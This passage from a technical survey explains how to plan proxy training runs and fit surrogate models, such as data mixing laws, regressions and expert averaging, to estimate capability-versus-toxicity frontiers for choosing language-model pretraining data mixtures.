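The log-linear law has a constant and one coefficient per domain, so fitting it to m domains takes at least m + 1 runs. To see how many more are worthwhile, Chen and colleagues trained c(m + 1) proxies, with c from 1 to 5, for sets of 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. They measured how far each chosen mixture fell short of the best one found for the same domains. The shortfall depended on c but hardly on m, and it was close to zero once c reached 3. The number of runs therefore only has to grow in proportion to the number of domains, not with its square, as some earlier work had assumed.

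| Domains (m) | Proxy runs, 3(m + 1) | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24 | 14 |
| 24 | 75 | 45 |
| 64 | 195 | 117 |

The last column assumes 0.6 GPU-hours per run. This is three times what Baniecki and colleagues needed for a 30-million-parameter proxy, because Chen and colleagues train theirs on three billion tokens instead of one billion.

The first m + 1 runs seem to provide most of the benefit. In a test that ended with 64 domains, choosing the mixture with c = 1 improved the score over the natural proportions by 10.8%, compared with 12.2% for c = 3.

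However, Chen and colleagues judged the number of runs by whether it led to one mixture that did well on one average score. A frontier requires accurate predictions over a larger part of the simplex, including mixtures that score poorly on that average but are very safe, so it is better to treat 3(m + 1) runs as a minimum.

A developer who mainly wants to know about one risky domain can manage with far fewer runs. When new domains are added to an existing mixture, Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the old domains in fixed proportions to each other and treating them as one. If a developer adds forum text to a 24-topic corpus, this leaves two domains and requires 9 runs instead of 78. In their test, which changed the set of domains five times, this method took 216 runs instead of 832 and kept 95% of the improvement. However, the resulting frontier would only cover mixtures with those fixed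 proportions, so it could miss a mixture that offsets the forum text by adding more of some other topic.

### How large

To choose a proxy size, Chen and colleagues trained small models and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the two rankings. They chose the 30-million-parameter size, which had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the large models. One-million-parameter models did poorly, which seems to conflict with RegMix's recommendation of that size. But Chen and colleagues found in RegMix's public code that its "1M" model was closer to their 15-million-parameter one.

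The right proxy size also depends on the objective. According to *Decouple Searching from Training*, tiny proxies tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code because they haven't had enough training. Baniecki and colleagues used proxies with 30 million parameters for science questions and commonsense reasoning, but 100 million for mathematics and code. A safety test that depends on following instructions may need even larger proxies. If so, training a subset of the mixtures at the larger size may take less compute than enlarging every proxy.

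The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, can matter as much as size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model separately on a web corpus and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original corpus gave better results than the other version at one learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one.

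They explain this by approximating how one training step changes the validation loss:

change ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. Suppose g_val · g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 10 for A and 2 for B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, so the ranking reverses.

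Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. They compared 23 ways of preparing training data, tuning the settings of the one-billion-parameter target models separately for each dataset. Lowering the proxies' learning rate by a factor of 30 or more raised their rank correlation with the target models above 0.95.

This result is about validation loss. A model trained at such a low learning rate learns much less from the same number of tokens, so the text it generates may be too poor for a toxicity classifier to score usefully. A developer who wants to measure toxicity could train at an ordinary learning rate, then repeat a few mixtures at a second rate to check whether they rank in the same order.

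### The same runs serve every objective

A developer can add a toxicity measure by evaluating the existing proxies, without training new ones. The same set of mixtures can also serve several objectives. Goos, Jones and Syafitri, in *I-optimal design of mixture experiments*, study how to choose mixtures that make a surrogate's predictions precise. Their formula depends on the mixtures and the form of the surrogate, but not on the measured results, so a set of mixtures that is best for predicting loss is also best for predicting toxicity, as long as the same form of surrogate suits both.

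Safety measures may still require more runs, because they are often noisier than loss. If the noise in toxicity is twice as large as the noise in loss, relative to how much each varies between mixtures, estimating toxicity with the same relative precision takes about four times as many runs. Sampling more outputs reduces the part of this noise that comes from the test itself. A toxicity rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 sampled outputs and 0.2 with 10,000. The rest of the noise comes from chance differences between training runs, which more sampling can't reduce.

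Some safety measurements require further training of the proxies. To measure toxicity after DPO, the developer has to run DPO on every proxy, and the 4chan experiment showed that DPO can change which mixtures are on the frontier. To measure how easily someone could restore filtered medical knowledge, the developer has to fine-tune every proxy on medical text. Both take less compute than pretraining the proxies again.

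Small models also have to give a usable signal. If they all tie on a refusal test, training more of the same size won't help. A cheap check is to train two proxies with different random seeds on each of a few very different mixtures. If the results differ as much between seeds as between mixtures, the developer needs a better test or a larger model. (A clear signal at this size may still not carry over to the target model.)

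### Data mixing as a mixture experiment

Random mixtures are easy to generate, but they may not be the most informative ones. Mao and Du borrow from the statistics of recipe problems, known as mixture experiments. They use a second-order Scheffé model, named after the statistician Henry Scheffé:

predicted loss = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where xᵢ is the share of domain i. The model has no separate constant because the shares sum to one, so adding a constant is the same as adding it to every βᵢ. It has no squared terms for a similar reason. With two domains, x₁² equals x₁ − x₁x₂, which the model already includes.

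The coefficient βᵢ is the predicted loss of a model trained only on domain i. The interaction coefficient βᵢⱼ measures how far the loss of a combination of two domains departs from the weighted average of their separate losses. A negative value means the combination has a lower loss than this average. If the objective were toxicity, a positive value would mean the two domains together produce more toxicity than the weighted average of their separate levels.

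Mao and Du fitted this model to RegMix's 512 proxy runs over 17 domains. The full model has 153 terms, and adding the 136 interactions improved the fit significantly. They then used a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, which left 63 interactions, 51 of them negative. The strongest, between arXiv papers and the web pages in Pile-CC, had a coefficient of −2.62. This interaction lowers the predicted loss by 2.62 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66 in an equal mixture of the two, and by 0.24 in a mixture of 10% arXiv and 90% Pile-CC. arXiv looked like one of the less useful domains judging by its own coefficient, so a model without interactions would undervalue it.

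The coefficients for single domains need more caution. Enron's corporate emails had the lowest one. Taken literally, this means that a model trained only on those emails would have a lower loss than a model trained on any other single domain. Karl (2026), in *A Sphericity Filter for Space-Filling Designs in Noisy Experiments*, warns that such coefficients can describe mixtures far from any the experimenter could run. Mao and Du likewise advise against reading the coefficients as estimates of the effect of training on a single domain.

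Mao and Du fitted three of the surrogates to all 512 runs, then tested how well each ranked other mixtures at three model sizes. The table gives rank correlations, with the share of correctly ordered pairs in brackets.

| Surrogate | 1M parameters | 60M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffé model without interactions | 0.902 (86.7%) | 0.892 (85.9%) | 0.879 (86.4%) |
| Scheffé model with selected interactions | 0.937 (89.4%) | 0.939 (89.6%) | 0.975 (93.7%) |
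| LightGBM | 0.990 (95.9%) | 0.986 (95.1%) | 0.962 (92.7%) |

The interactions help at every size. LightGBM is better at the two smaller sizes. The difference at one billion parameters is small and was measured on only 64 test mixtures, so it could easily be due to chance.

These correlations are high, but a frontier combines several rankings, so errors accumulate. If a surrogate orders 93.7% of pairs of mixtures correctly on each of two objectives, and its errors are independent, it orders about 88% of pairs correctly on both. With three objectives, this falls to 82%. Mixtures near the frontier may also be harder to rank than average, because their results are often close.

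### Choosing mixtures for precise predictions

Mao and Du choose mixtures by I-optimality, which means making the average variance of the predictions as low as possible. Let f(x) be the list of shares and products of shares in the Scheffé model for mixture x, and let Z be a table with one such list for each proxy run. If the measurement noise has variance σ², the variance of the prediction at x is

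σ² f(x)ᵀ (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ f(x)

and an I-optimal set of runs minimizes the average of this over the simplex.

With two domains, a surrogate without interactions is a straight line in one domain's share. If the developer trains two proxies at shares of 0 and 1, the average variance of the line's predictions is 0.67σ². If the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, it is 4.67σ², because noise in two nearby points can tilt the line a lot. Extreme mixtures are therefore more informative if the true relationship is a straight line.

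Estimating interactions between domains also requires runs on mixtures of domains. For three domains and a second-order model, Goos and colleagues found that the best seven runs are the three single domains, the three equal mixtures of two domains, and the equal mixture of all three. These runs give an average prediction variance of 0.495σ². Replacing the three-domain mixture with a repeat of a single domain raises that variance by a quarter.

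Mao and Du's best 512-run plan for 17 domains has a similar pattern. Most shares are 0, and most of the rest are close to 0.5 or 1. When they generated 1,000 sets of 512 random mixtures, the average prediction variance was typically 12 to 14 times higher than with the best plan.

The saving in runs was much smaller. Mao and Du simulated results for plans of different sizes, refitted the Scheffé model, and used it to rank the 64 mixtures tested at one billion parameters. The optimal plans needed roughly 350 runs to match RegMix's original 512. That would save almost a third, though Mao and Du describe the saving as about 25%, which would mean 384 runs were needed. A likely reason is that much of the variance they eliminated was in extreme parts of the simplex, while the 64 test mixtures probably resembled RegMix's random ones.

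The simulation also assumes that the fitted surface is correct. Mao and Du generated the results from their own second-order model, added random noise, and fitted the same kind of model again. They trained no new language models, so the simulation can't show whether real loss is close enough to this surface for the extreme mixtures to be useful. A proxy trained half on Enron emails and half on chat logs may be little help in predicting the loss of a model trained on a mixture with 5% of each.

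The choice of surrogate affects the number of runs even more. For 17 domains, the Olmix rule gives 54 runs, far fewer than Mao and Du's 350. But Chen and colleagues tested whether the runs were enough to find one good mixture, while Mao and Du tested whether they were enough to rank many mixtures correctly, which is closer to what estimating a frontier requires. A second-order Scheffé model for m domains has m(m + 1)/2 terms, which is 28 for 7 domains, 300 for 24 and 2,080 for 64. Removing weak interactions reduces the number of runs needed, but the developer doesn't know in advance which ones are weak.

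### Extreme mixtures in real training runs

Baniecki and colleagues tested extreme mixtures by training real models. They put the domains in random order and gave each in turn its maximum share until the shares summed to one. They then reversed the order for the next run. For example, if four domains in order had maximum shares of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two runs would use the mixtures (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The maximum shares ensured that the full-size model would not have to repeat any text.

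With 24 domains and 512 proxies, surrogates fitted well to both extreme and random mixtures. With 288 domains, they fitted much better to extreme mixtures. Surrogates fitted to 1,024 random mixtures had a rank correlation of at most 0.39 with the measured results, and those fitted to 512 extreme mixtures did better. With so many domains, nearly every random mixture that respected the maximum shares was close to the natural proportions, so scores on one benchmark varied only a fifth as much as with extreme mixtures. This left little for the surrogate to learn from.

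The 288-domain result also shows that having enough runs isn't sufficient by itself. Baniecki and colleagues trained more than the 867 runs given by the rule 3(m + 1). But when they applied the Olmix method to the random mixtures, the resulting one-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on a set of science questions, no better than the 43.6% from the natural proportions. Using extreme mixtures and a linear surrogate gave 51.1%.

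The disadvantage of this plan is that it sets nearly every share to either zero or the maximum, so it can't show whether toxicity rises quickly at first and then levels off. Karl notes that in medicine formulation, mixtures at the edge of the allowed region may fail altogether, and favours plans that also cover the interior. A failed proxy run still produces a loss, but fitting that one unusual result may make the surrogate less accurate elsewhere.

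### Extra runs for a frontier

A search for one good mixture can concentrate on the region where that mixture is likely to be. A frontier extends from the best mixture for one objective to the best mixture for another, and these may be far apart. In the toy example from the introduction, loss is lowest at a forum share of 0.3 and toxicity is lowest at zero, so proxy runs clustered around 0.3 would provide little information about the low-toxicity end of the frontier.

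In Olmix, Chen and colleagues centred one set of runs on a mixture they had selected for its poor score, and the final mixture was clearly worse than those from the other two centres. A mixture that is good for capability may be bad for safety, so centring runs on it could similarly make the safety surrogate worse.

One solution is to train the proxies in two batches. The developer spreads the first batch across a wide range of mixtures, fits a surrogate for each objective, and predicts the best mixture for each, along with a few compromises. The developer then trains the second batch on mixtures near those predictions. *Decouple Searching from Training* describes a method, CLIMB, that repeatedly samples mixtures with high predicted scores, which makes its predictions more accurate among the best mixtures. To estimate a frontier, the developer would do this for every objective and for the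 compromises between them. Mao and Du also propose using early results to choose later runs, but they have not tested the idea.

Low shares of risky data need their own training runs, because safety can change quickly in that range. In the 4chan experiment, toxicity after DPO on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.67 with no 4chan text, 13.02 at 10% and 15.97 at 20%. A developer who trained only at 0% and 20% and drew a straight line between the results would predict 22.82 at 10%, almost ten points too high, and would not learn that toxicity was lower at 10% than at either end.

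The standard plans can easily skip this region. Mao and Du's best plan mostly uses shares of 0, 0.5 and 1. For topics, Chen and colleagues recommend leaving some domains out of each run, which they do by setting any share below 5% to zero. In the earlier example, the limit on repeated data capped a forum domain of 10 billion tokens at a 4% share. Every run that included forum text would then exceed the limit, and the surrogate would have to estimate the effect of the forum shares that the developer could actually use without any runs at those shares.

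The I-optimality criterion can take this into account. Karl replaces the plain average over all mixtures with an average weighted towards "where predictions matter". A developer could put more weight on forum shares below 5%, which would make toxicity predictions there more precise. The surrogate must also be able to represent a curve that falls and then rises, because precise coefficient estimates won't correct the wrong shape.

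For 24 domains and two objectives, a reasonable plan might start with the 75 runs from the Olmix rule and add 25:

- five near the predicted best mixture for capability
- five near the predicted best mixture for safety
- five along the predicted frontier between them
- ten with forum shares of 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, keeping the other domains in fixed proportions and using two random seeds for each share

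At 0.6 GPU-hours per run, the plan would take about 60 GPU-hours. Nobody has tested this split, and a noisy safety measure could justify many more runs at low shares. The repeated seeds would show how noisy the measure is. If two proxies with the same 2% forum share differ in toxicity by as much as the 1% and 5% mixtures do, the developer can't yet tell which of those mixtures is safer.

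## Fitting a predictor for each objective

After the proxy runs, the developer has a table with one row per mixture and one column per objective. A surrogate fitted to a column predicts that objective for mixtures that weren't used in a run. Each kind of surrogate makes assumptions about how outcomes depend on the shares, and some of these assumptions only make sense when the objective is a loss.

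### Data mixing laws

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, started with two domains: code from GitHub and the web pages in Pile-CC. They trained small models on five mixtures and measured the loss on each domain. After they subtracted a constant, the logarithm of a domain's loss was close to a straight line in that domain's share. Extended to m domains, the law is

L = c + k exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … + tₘrₘ)

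where rⱼ is the share of domain j. The constant c is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove. A negative tⱼ means that text from domain j lowers the loss. Most scaling laws are power laws, but a power law would make the loss on code infinite for a model trained on no code, and such models still predict code tolerably well.

The formula seems to have m + 2 coefficients, which is how Ye and colleagues count them, but one is redundant. Suppose we add the same number a to every tⱼ. The shares sum to one, so the exponent grows by exactly a and the exponential by a factor of eᵃ. Dividing k by eᵃ cancels this, and every prediction stays the same. If k is positive, we can therefore absorb it into the exponent:

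L = c + exp(s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₘrₘ), where sⱼ = tⱼ + ln k

This leaves m + 1 free parameters. In the toy example, the loss curve has c = 2.50, s = ln 0.20 = −1.61 for filtered web text, and s = −1.61 − 8 = −9.61 for forum text. With exactly m + 1 runs, the curve will usually pass through every point, including the noise, so the developer can't tell a good fit from a bad one. The Olmix rule of 3(m + 1) runs provides three for each free parameter.

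To test the law with three domains, Ye and colleagues fitted it to 24 mixtures and used it to predict the losses for 8 others. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Always guessing the middle of the observed range gave errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

A single law can't represent every objective, though. Because the exponential always increases with its exponent, minimizing L means minimizing a weighted sum of the shares, and such a sum is smallest at a corner of the simplex. The predicted best mixture is therefore a single domain, unless data limits rule it out. That is reasonable for the loss on code but wrong for toxicity after DPO in the 4chan experiment, because toxicity fell and then rose as the forum share increased.

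Ye and colleagues had the same problem with validation sets that contain several kinds of text. They add up K exponentials, one for each hidden domain in the validation text, because such a sum can fall and then rise. With m training domains, the sum has Km + 1 free parameters. They usually set K to 30, so seven training domains give 211 parameters, which they fitted to only 20 mixtures. They argue that this works because most domains barely affect each other and because regularization keeps the unneeded coefficients small. However, they chose those 20 mixtures from 40 by looking for the group that best predicted all 40, so the errors on those 40 probably make the law look more accurate than it is.

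To extend the method to larger models, they trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on each mixture, extrapolated the losses to a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and fitted the law to the extrapolated losses. The default mixture would have needed 48% more training steps to match the mixture they chose. Extrapolation is useful for estimating a frontier because it predicts the size of each loss as well as the ranking of mixtures. But it relies on loss falling predictably as models grow, and toxicity may not fall predictably.

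### Regression on the shares

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made fewer assumptions about the shape. It fitted two regressions to its 512 proxies of one million parameters: a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and LightGBM. LightGBM adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. Each tree sorts mixtures by tests such as whether the share of web pages is above 20%, and assigns one value to all mixtures with the same test results.

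Either regression can predict any number that the developer measures on the proxies, including a toxicity rate. Liu and colleagues chose a single target, the loss on Pile-CC. They had difficulty lowering the loss on every domain at once, and across their 64 larger models, the Pile-CC loss correlated with benchmark scores more strongly than any other domain's loss. With one target, the method returns one mixture, the average of the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss.

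Both regressions have drawbacks for estimating a frontier. Linear regression puts the best mixture at a corner, just as a single mixing law does. Trees predict in steps. For example, a tree that splits the forum share at 0.1 and 0.2 predicts only three toxicity values, so by the pass/fail argument a frontier of loss against that prediction has at most three outcomes. Hundreds of trees make the steps much finer, but their predictions rarely go far beyond the proxy runs' results, so they are unlikely to reveal that an untried mixture is much safer than all the tried ones.

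### One model per domain

Another approach trains one model, called an expert, on each domain and combines the experts' predictions. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls this a Mixture of Data Experts (MDE). MDE estimates the loss for a mixture by averaging the probabilities that the experts give to each token, weighting each expert by its domain's share of the mixture, and computing the loss from those averages.

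Here is an invented example with two experts and a validation text of two tokens:

| Forum share | Probability of token 1 | Probability of token 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (web expert alone) | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.130 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 1.73 |
| 1 (forum expert alone) | 0.050 | 0.400 | 1.96 |

Each expert is good at one token and bad at the other, so the equal mixture has the lowest loss. The developer only has to run the experts on the validation text once. After that, computing the loss of each new mixture takes a weighted sum and a logarithm per token.

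Averaging with fixed weights is an approximation. Belenki and colleagues prove that the ideal model for a mixture is a weighted average of the ideal models for its domains, with weights that depend on the preceding text. If code makes up 10% of the mixture and an opening line is 1,000 times as common in code as elsewhere, then after that line the code expert should get a weight of 100/(100 + 0.9), or about 99%, rather than the 10% that MDE gives it.

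This may be why MDE predicts losses badly but ranks mixtures well. On 48 test mixtures, its squared error was more than twice that of predicting the same average loss for every mixture, yet its rank correlation was 0.91. Belenki and colleagues therefore also fitted ordinary regressions that take its predictions as inputs alongside the shares. These are the rank correlations for average loss over seven training domains. Every surrogate was fitted to 25 mixtures, except MDE used on its own.

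| Surrogate | Shares only | Shares and MDE predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian process | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees, as in RegMix | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Data mixing law | 0.92 | not tested |
| MDE alone (7 experts) | n/a | 0.91 |

Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, use the same kind of average to find the best mixture directly. Their theorem concerns ideal models trained with cross-entropy (the usual language-model loss) or squared error. If the domains differ only in their outputs and not in their inputs, the ideal model for a mixture is exactly the weighted average of the ideal models for the domains. They treat text generation as having no input, so the condition holds. Finding the best mixture then means choosing shares that minimize the average of

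−ln(r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + rₘpₘ)

over the target text, where pⱼ is the probability from the model for domain j. This function is convex, so simple gradient steps reach the lowest value without getting stuck elsewhere. In the two-token example, they lead to a forum share of exactly 0.5.

The method works surprisingly well even though real proxies are far from ideal. Thudi and colleagues trained one proxy for each of seven domains, using a total of 1% of the compute of a full 160-million-parameter run. The resulting mixtures lowered the loss of a 410-million-parameter model by 1% to 5% on four target datasets. In their chemistry experiments, models retrained on the chosen mixture did much better than the averaged proxies. So averaging proxies can identify a good mixture without reliably estimating how well a model trained on it will perform.

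MixMin's convexity also depends on lower loss being better. If the safety objective were a high loss on harmful text, the developer would be maximizing a convex function, and the maximum would be at a corner. In the two-token example, both corners have a loss of 1.96. A low loss on written refusals fits the method better, although it has the problems with reference answers described earlier.

*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) averages the models' parameters instead of their predictions. It briefly trains a separate copy of one pretrained model on each domain, then merges the copies using the candidate mixture's shares as weights. When training is short, merging gives almost the same model as training on the mixture, because a small training step changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient, and the mixture's gradient is the weighted average of the domain gradients. With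 four domains, this took 20 billion training tokens in total, whereas ten ordinary trial runs would have taken two trillion.

A merged model can write text, so the developer can test it for toxicity or refusals like any other model. Wang and colleagues evaluated 40 merged models and fitted a separate set of boosted trees to each capability. Mixtures ranked similarly whether they were scored with merged or trained models, with a rank correlation above 0.9, but the scores differed by a consistent offset. The models being merged must share a starting point, and Belenki and colleagues confirmed that averaging the parameters of models pretrained separately from scratch doesn't work, so merging suits later stages of training.

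### Which surrogates can predict a safety score

| Surrogate | Training runs for m domains | Toxicity or refusal rate as target? |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixing law | At least m + 1 mixtures | Possible, but one exponential can't fall and then rise |
| Linear regression | At least m mixtures | Yes, if the effect of each share is roughly constant |
| Boosted trees | Often more than 100 mixtures | Yes |
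| BiMix power law | A few mixtures | No, only the loss on a training domain |
| MDE alone | m experts | No, only the loss on fixed text |
| Regression with MDE predictions | m experts and some mixtures | Yes, though untested for safety |
| MixMin | m models | No, only cross-entropy or squared error |
| MergeMix | m short runs from a shared model | Yes, by testing merged models |

BiMix predicts the loss on a domain from that domain's share alone, so it can predict the loss on refusals only if the developer makes refusals a domain in the pretraining mixture. In principle, a developer could also sample text from the MDE average and score it for toxicity, but this would require running every expert for every token and repeating the sampling for each mixture, which would remove most of MDE's advantage.

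Almost all the evidence for data mixing laws concerns loss. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a theory of why the laws work, but it mainly covers loss on the training domains and leaves downstream tasks to future research.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts losses from the mixture, then predicts benchmark accuracy from those losses. The second step had low error on 14 benchmarks and takes little extra training, because each run provides many checkpoints with both a loss and a score. This approach could work for toxicity, but only if models with similar losses have similar toxicity. After DPO in the 4chan experiment, models trained on the clean and 5% mixtures had almost the same loss on web text but very different toxicity. The developer would therefore also have to include losses on other text, such as abusive posts, and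 check whether they account for the difference.

### From separate predictors to a frontier

With a surrogate for each objective, a developer can estimate the frontier in four steps:

1. Fit each surrogate to the same proxy runs.
2. Generate many candidate mixtures that respect the limits on repeated data.
3. Predict every objective for every candidate.
4. Discard each candidate that another one dominates.

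For two objectives, the last step is to sort the candidates by predicted loss, lowest first, breaking ties by lower predicted toxicity. The developer then goes through the list once and keeps each candidate whose predicted toxicity is lower than that of every candidate before it. This step doesn't require preference weights. Liu and colleagues report that predicting one target for a million mixtures took less than 10 seconds of processor time, so speed is not an obstacle.

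Prediction errors tend to make the predicted frontier too optimistic rather than cancelling out. A candidate whose loss and toxicity are both underestimated is likely to stay on the predicted frontier, and it may eliminate a better candidate with accurate predictions. Having more candidates makes this more likely to happen.

Belenki and colleagues came close to mapping a frontier in this way. They used the same 25 proxy runs to choose three mixtures: one for low loss on the training domains, one for low loss on text from question-answering tasks, and one for both. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on these mixtures and on mixtures from earlier work. The table gives the models' perplexities, sorted by perplexity on the training domains, and the last column shows whether each mixture is dominated.

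| Mixture | Training domains | Task text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for training domains | 8.04 | 22.89 | on frontier |
| DoGE | 8.07 | 22.56 | on frontier |
| Equal shares | 8.08 | 22.86 | dominated |
| DoReMi | 8.16 | 22.32 | on frontier |
| Dataset's natural proportions | 8.45 | 20.81 | on frontier |
| Data mixing law | 8.48 | 22.69 | dominated |
| Chosen for both | 9.26 | 20.59 | on frontier |
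| Chosen for task text | 10.44 | 19.96 | on frontier |

All three chosen mixtures are on the frontier of these eight, and two of them are its ends. The natural proportions also do well. Compared with them, the mixture chosen for both objectives lowers perplexity on task text by only 0.22 and raises it on the training domains by 0.81. Someone who saw only the three chosen mixtures would miss this option. (The comparison says little about data mixing laws in general, because Belenki and colleagues reused published shares instead of fitting the law to their own runs.)

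Developers already fit a separate predictor for each objective. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoMixer, which helped set the pretraining mixture for a coding model with 33 billion parameters. Poolside trained about 60 proxies on mixtures of more than 50 groups of data, then fitted a nonlinear regression for each of five capabilities, including coding, mathematics and commonsense reasoning. Because there were not many more runs than groups, AutoMixer depends on staying near a hand-designed mixture.

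Poolside then maximized a weighted sum of the five predictions, which gave one mixture. A three-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture scored 43% higher on HumanEval+, a coding test, and 41% higher on GSM8K than one trained on the hand-designed mixture. It scored 6.8% lower on ARC-C, a set of science questions, and about 1% lower on three commonsense tests, so neither mixture dominates the other. Without further proxy runs, the five regressions could also have predicted how much of the coding gain Poolside would have to give up to avoid those losses.

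### Recovering the toy frontier from five noisy runs

The toy example makes it possible to compare an estimated frontier with the true one. Suppose the developer doesn't know the formulas and trains five proxies. These invented measurements differ from the true values by up to 0.006 in loss and about 0.010 in toxicity:

| Forum share | Measured loss | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.705 | 0.109 |
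| 0.075 | 2.607 | 0.118 |
| 0.15 | 2.554 | 0.165 |
| 0.225 | 2.537 | 0.239 |
| 0.30 | 2.520 | 0.359 |

Fitting a data mixing law to each column by least squares gives

- predicted loss = 2.510 + 0.195 exp(−9.5x)
- predicted toxicity = 0.075 + 0.028 exp(7.7x)

The true formulas are 2.50 + 0.20 exp(−8x) for loss and 0.05 + 0.05 exp(6x) for toxicity, so some of the fitted coefficients are far off. The fitted curves are much more accurate than the coefficients because the coefficients' errors largely offset each other. For shares between 0 and 0.3, the predictions are off by at most about 0.005 for loss and 0.009 for toxicity.

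Predicted loss always falls and predicted toxicity always rises with the forum share, so every share is on the estimated frontier, which is correct. The errors are in where the frontier lies. Here is what the developer would conclude for three toxicity ceilings:

| Toxicity ceiling | Best share: true | Best share: estimated | Lowest loss: true | Lowest loss: estimated | True toxicity at the estimated share |
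|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.116 | 0.126 | 2.579 | 2.569 | 0.156 |
| 0.20 | 0.183 | 0.193 | 2.546 | 2.542 | 0.209 |
| 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.236 | 2.531 | 2.531 | 0.257 |

All three estimated shares would produce toxicity above their ceilings, because the fitted toxicity curve is too low in the middle of the range. At a ceiling of 0.15, the errors in the two curves, though each is small at a given share, also combine to make the estimated frontier 0.010 too low in loss, twice the largest error in the loss curve. The developer would also underestimate the benefit of raising the ceiling from 0.15 to 0.20 by about a sixth. Aiming for a predicted toxicity somewhat below the ceiling is a sensible precaution.

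Different noise would produce different errors, and training four proxies at each share instead of one would roughly halve the errors. Even so, this case is favourable because the fitted formulas have the same form as the true ones. With real models, the form may also be wrong, and repeating runs doesn't fix that.

### A fitted frontier from machine translation

The clearest published example of fitting a frontier to models trained with different data shares comes from translation. In *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained over 200 models that each translate between English and several other languages. Each translation direction, such as English to German, is a domain with its own share of the training data, and the loss on each direction is an objective.

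With two directions, they varied one share from 10% to 90%. When both had millions of examples, giving one direction a larger share always improved it and worsened the other, so every mixture was on the frontier. They then replaced the 10 million examples for English to Chinese with 260,000. Translation into Chinese improved as its share rose from 10% to 20%, then gradually got worse up to 90%. The other direction also got worse as its share shrank. The same happened with three directions and with larger models.

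Chen and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. A larger share makes the model devote more of its capacity to a direction, but it also makes the model see the same examples more often and overfit to them. Their double power law has a term for each effect. For a model with 64 million parameters, the fitted law is

loss = (0.07p)^(−0.20) + (D^(−0.33) − 0.50) · (1.18p)^(1.21) + M

where p is the direction's share, D is its number of examples in millions, and M is a constant for each direction. The first term falls as the share grows. The second rises, and it is larger when there are fewer examples.

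The law was fitted in three steps. The first estimated the capacity term from a French direction with 10 million examples, where overfitting hardly matters. The second kept that term fixed and estimated the overfitting term from a German direction with 260,000 examples. The third used further runs with different amounts of data to estimate how overfitting depends on D.

We can use the law to calculate a frontier for a small direction with 0.26 million examples and a large one with 4.6 million. For the small direction, D^(−0.33) − 0.50 is 1.06. At a share of 0.3, the capacity term is 2.165 and the overfitting term is 0.302, for a total of 2.467. The table leaves out M because it is the same for every mixture and doesn't affect dominance.

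| Share of small direction | Loss, small direction | Loss, large direction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.777 | 1.851 | on frontier |
| 0.2 | 2.533 | 1.877 | on frontier |
| 0.3 | 2.467 | 1.911 | on frontier |
| 0.4 | 2.472 | 1.954 | dominated |
| 0.5 | 2.515 | 2.010 | dominated |
| 0.6 | 2.583 | 2.086 | dominated |
| 0.7 | 2.669 | 2.195 | dominated |
| 0.8 | 2.768 | 2.367 | dominated |
| 0.9 | 2.878 | 2.705 | dominated |

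The small direction's loss is lowest at a share of about 0.34. Raising the share further increases the loss for both directions, so every larger share is dominated. Six of the nine mixtures in the sweep are not on the frontier.

The law can be tested on Chen and colleagues' later experiments, which they did not use to fit it. They trained models on 4.6 million German and 260,000 Hindi examples, using five common settings of a rule that sets each language's share from the dataset sizes. The Hindi shares below follow from that rule, and the losses are averages over three random seeds.

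| Hindi share | German loss | Hindi loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.41 | 3.20 | on frontier |
| 19% | 1.44 | 2.56 | on frontier |
| 36% | 1.55 | 2.51 | on frontier |
| 43% | 1.60 | 2.59 | dominated |
| 49% | 1.68 | 2.69 | dominated |

The lowest Hindi loss is at 36%, close to the predicted 34%. However, the law underestimates how much the loss rises between 36% and 49%, predicting an increase of 0.05 when the measured increase is 0.18. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with the share that the law recommends for Hindi alone, and its Hindi loss was 2.45. If that share was 34%, as the formula implies, it is hard to see why the loss at 36% should be 0.06 higher, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

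Chen and colleagues also tested the law on translation into English from ten languages, six of which were not in the earlier experiments. It explained 86% of the variation in loss for directions with little data and 92% for those with a lot. Changing the exponent on D from −0.33 to −0.25 raised these figures to 91% and 97%. So the shape of the law seems to carry over to new translation directions better than its exact coefficients.

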